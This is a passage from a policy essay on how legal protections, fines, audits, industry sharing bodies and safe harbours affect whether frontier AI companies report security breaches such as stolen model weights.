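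Nobody outside government knows whether the final rule will keep these protections. CISA missed its legal deadline for the rule, and a shutdown of its parent department delayed it further. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) reported on 6 October that the rule had reached the White House budget office for review. The text was not yet public, and companies could still lobby over which firms and incidents it should cover. The office often finishes such reviews within weeks, but Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

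### What the state AI laws leave unprotected

The California, New York and Illinois AI laws exempt companies' reports from public-records requests, which keeps journalists from getting them that way but doesn't stop plaintiffs from seeking them in a lawsuit. California's SB 53 doesn't say that a company keeps its legal privileges when it files a report, and it doesn't ban the use of a report in court. It also doesn't stop the attorney general from using a company's report to seek a penalty against it. The table compares California's terms with the federal ones.

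| Risk to the company | CISA 2015 | CIRCIA | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist requests the report | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Reporting waives privilege | No waiver | No waiver | No protection |
| Plaintiffs use the report in court | No protection | Barred | No protection |
| Regulators use the report | Barred against lawful activities | Barred if the report is their only source | No protection |
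| Someone sues over the act of reporting | Barred if the company used the right channel | Barred for required reports | No protection |
| Someone sues over the breach | No protection | No protection | No protection |

SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement of the incident, so a company can reduce its risk in California by writing very little. The state then learns less than it would if the report had better protection. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own. If the state accepted CIRCIA reports, companies would gain the federal protection in court, but California's regulators could probably use the reports' contents.

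These protections reduce the risk of losing investors' confidence only by making a leak less likely. A listed company must still publicly disclose a material breach unless the attorney general allows a delay.

### Why fines may hit the wrong companies

A government could instead punish companies that don't report breaches. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a law that requires companies to report breaches and enforces this with audits and fines. The main difficulty with such a law is that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

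In the model, reporting costs a company an amount *D*, which covers paperwork and any bad publicity. The regulator audits a share *a* of the companies that report nothing. An audit always finds a breach if there was one, and the company then pays a fine *F* as well as *D*, because the breach has come out anyway. A company that knows about a breach therefore expects to pay:

report: *D*

stay silent: *a* × (*D* + *F*)

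Reporting becomes the cheaper choice when the regulator audits at least this share:

minimum audit rate = *D* ÷ (*D* + *F*)

Without audits, the law achieves nothing, however large the fine. If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme apply this to Germany, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, and get 40,000 audits. A higher fine reduces the number of audits, but the companies that never noticed their breaches then pay more when an audit catches them:

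| Fine, compared with the cost of reporting | Share to audit | Audits in Germany | Total paid by a company caught with a breach it had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40,000 | 2 × *D* |
| 4 times | 20% | 16,000 | 5 × *D* |
| 9 times | 10% | 8,000 | 10 × *D* |

Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20 per cent of breaches, which they consider optimistic. In their model, if 100 companies each had a breach, 80 would notice it, and all 80 would report if audits were frequent enough. The other 20 would not report because they would not know about their breaches. If the regulator audited half of those 20, it would fine ten companies, all for failing to report breaches they had not noticed.

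That may be fair, since a company holding something dangerous arguably has a duty to notice when someone steals it, and the risk of a fine encourages it to look. But Laube and Böhme find that too many audits make companies spend more on security than is good for society. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), suggests that compulsory reporting can also lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, depending on how the regulator enforces the requirement.

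They conclude that fines and audits are hard to set at levels that leave society better off. Compulsory reporting works best when breaches spread easily from one company to another, reporting is cheap, companies detect most breaches, and the authority gives other companies useful warnings. They add that nobody has shown how useful those warnings are in practice.

The calculation probably makes fines look worse than they are. It treats fines as a loss to society, although the money goes to the government, which could spend it on something useful. It also leaves out the cost of the audits, which has the opposite effect of making fines look better. And it includes only two identical companies, so it can't represent an industry where a few firms hold the most valuable secrets.

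For frontier AI, the number of audits is unlikely to be an obstacle. If ten companies trained the most capable models, auditing half of them each year would take five audits, not 40,000. The larger problem is that the fine is too small. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion faced an expected cost of about $178 million from reporting confidentially, because the report might leak. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the state would have to audit 99.4 per cent of silent companies before reporting became cheaper than staying silent. If it audited only one in ten, the fine would have to be about $1.6 billion.

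Laws that make reporting safer reduce *D*, so a regulator needs fewer audits and smaller fines. If better confidentiality cut the expected cost of a report from $178 million to $20 million, a fine of $180 million would be enough at the same one-in-ten audit rate. Legal protection and compulsion therefore work better together than alone. CIRCIA combines them, but without fines or routine audits.

Experience in Europe suggests that a deadline alone doesn't ensure prompt reporting. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, finds that late reporting remains common there despite clear limits of 72 hours for personal-data breaches and 24 hours for a first warning from essential services. One cause is that investigators' findings don't fit easily into the legal forms. Companies can also influence when the reporting period starts,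 because regulators often rely on the discovery date the company gives them, as *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* points out. A company that wants more time has a motive to give a later date.

### Sharing through an industry body

Companies can also warn one another through an industry body that removes the victim's name and can pass the warning to government. American banks, hospitals and electricity companies have had such bodies, called information sharing and analysis centres, for years. The leading AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. CISA 2015 also protects this kind of sharing. Its exemption from antitrust law is especially important here because the companies are direct competitors.

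Research on such bodies gives mixed predictions for AI. In one model that Laube and Böhme review, companies share more information when an attack on one puts the others in greater danger, and share nothing when it doesn't endanger them. Frontier developers use many of the same cloud providers and suppliers, so a flaw that exposes one may well expose the rest. But in another model they describe, companies don't share if their data is interchangeable rather than more valuable in combination. This may apply to AI developers, because two leading models are close substitutes, at least for a thief who needs only one.

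Removing the victim's name also protects a company much less in a small industry. A hospital that reports an attack anonymously is one of thousands, but if one of six frontier developers reports that someone has stolen its weights, each of the others can narrow the victim down to five companies, and a detail such as the cloud provider may identify it. The same problem affects the anonymised summaries that California will publish and the warnings that CISA sends out under CIRCIA. An agency could wait and combine several incidents into one warning, but a warning about an active intruder is much less useful after a few days.

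The definitions in CISA 2015 may also need updating. Daniel thinks they arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The attacker may use ordinary paid accounts and never break into anything, so it's unclear whether a list of those accounts counts as a threat indicator.

### Safe harbours

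A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. In a memo on 7 December 2026, the White House told federal agencies to look for ways to encourage voluntary reporting. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, reports that agencies have a year to act and that the memo aims to reduce companies' liability. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응*, a South Korean news article citing Bloomberg, adds that the memo includes incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. A theft of model weights fits that description very well.

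The memo can do little to protect companies from lawsuits. A president can tell agencies to be more lenient with companies that report, and agencies can promise not to base a penalty on a voluntary report. Only Congress can take away an investor's or customer's existing right to sue under federal law, or override state law. The memo doesn't bind state attorneys general, and a state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Agencies may take until December 2027 to act, and a later president could reverse the policy. An official quoted in the Korean article said companies would remain responsible for dealing with incidents and preventing new ones.

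American aviation has had a safe harbour for reports since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the aviation regulator discovers a violation by other means, it normally imposes no penalty on a pilot who reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which probably makes pilots more willing to report to it. CAISI also has no power to penalise AI companies, so it could play a similar role. But a theft of model weights is more like an accident than a near miss, so a scheme with the same exclusions might not cover it.

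Since 2018, Ohio law has given companies a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programmes reasonably followed a recognised standard before the breach. This avoids rewarding careless companies, but it gives companies no extra reason to report, because the defence applies whether or not they tell the government. A law could instead protect only companies that had reasonable security and reported promptly.

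Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to deal with state reporting rules. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with enough access might learn of a breach even if the company didn't report it, which would give the company less reason to keep quiet. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision fits an incident like the attack on Hugging Face better than the theft of a model, because the thief decides what a stolen model does.

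### The case against immunity

The strongest objection to protecting companies from lawsuits is that the risk of being sued gives them a reason to invest in security. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $100 million in lawsuits, and a $2 million upgrade would halve that chance. The upgrade saves $2.5 million on average, so it is worth buying. If a law cut that cost to $40 million for any company that reported, the upgrade would save only $1 million, and the company might not bother. The people harmed by a breach would also bear more of the loss.

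This objection is much stronger against immunity for the breach than against immunity for the report. CISA 2015 and CIRCIA leave the company fully liable for poor security. Under CIRCIA, plaintiffs can't use the report that the company wrote for the government, but they can still use the logs, the emails and the engineers' testimony. A plaintiff who could have won before the company reported should still be able to win afterwards.

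Lawyers could still use the shield to hide more than Congress intended. They might have investigators write their most candid account only for CISA and keep every other record short, leaving plaintiffs very little in the documents they could obtain. But about half the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed already told investigators not to write a final report. When a company would otherwise write no report, plaintiffs lose little if it writes one for CISA alone, and the government learns much more.

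The limits on regulators are harder to defend. A report may show CISA that a company ignored repeated warnings about its security, but other agencies may be unable to use that report to make the company improve. They could investigate independently if they learned of the breach another way, but they may have no other source if the theft never becomes public. A serious weakness in the protection of model weights could therefore remain, and misuse of stolen weights could hurt people who have never dealt with the company.

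Congress could withhold protection from companies that had been grossly negligent or had lied, as the aviation scheme does for deliberate violations. But each exception makes the protection less certain. A company that has just found an intruder doesn't know whether a court will call its security grossly negligent, and its lawyers have to decide within hours whether to send the report.
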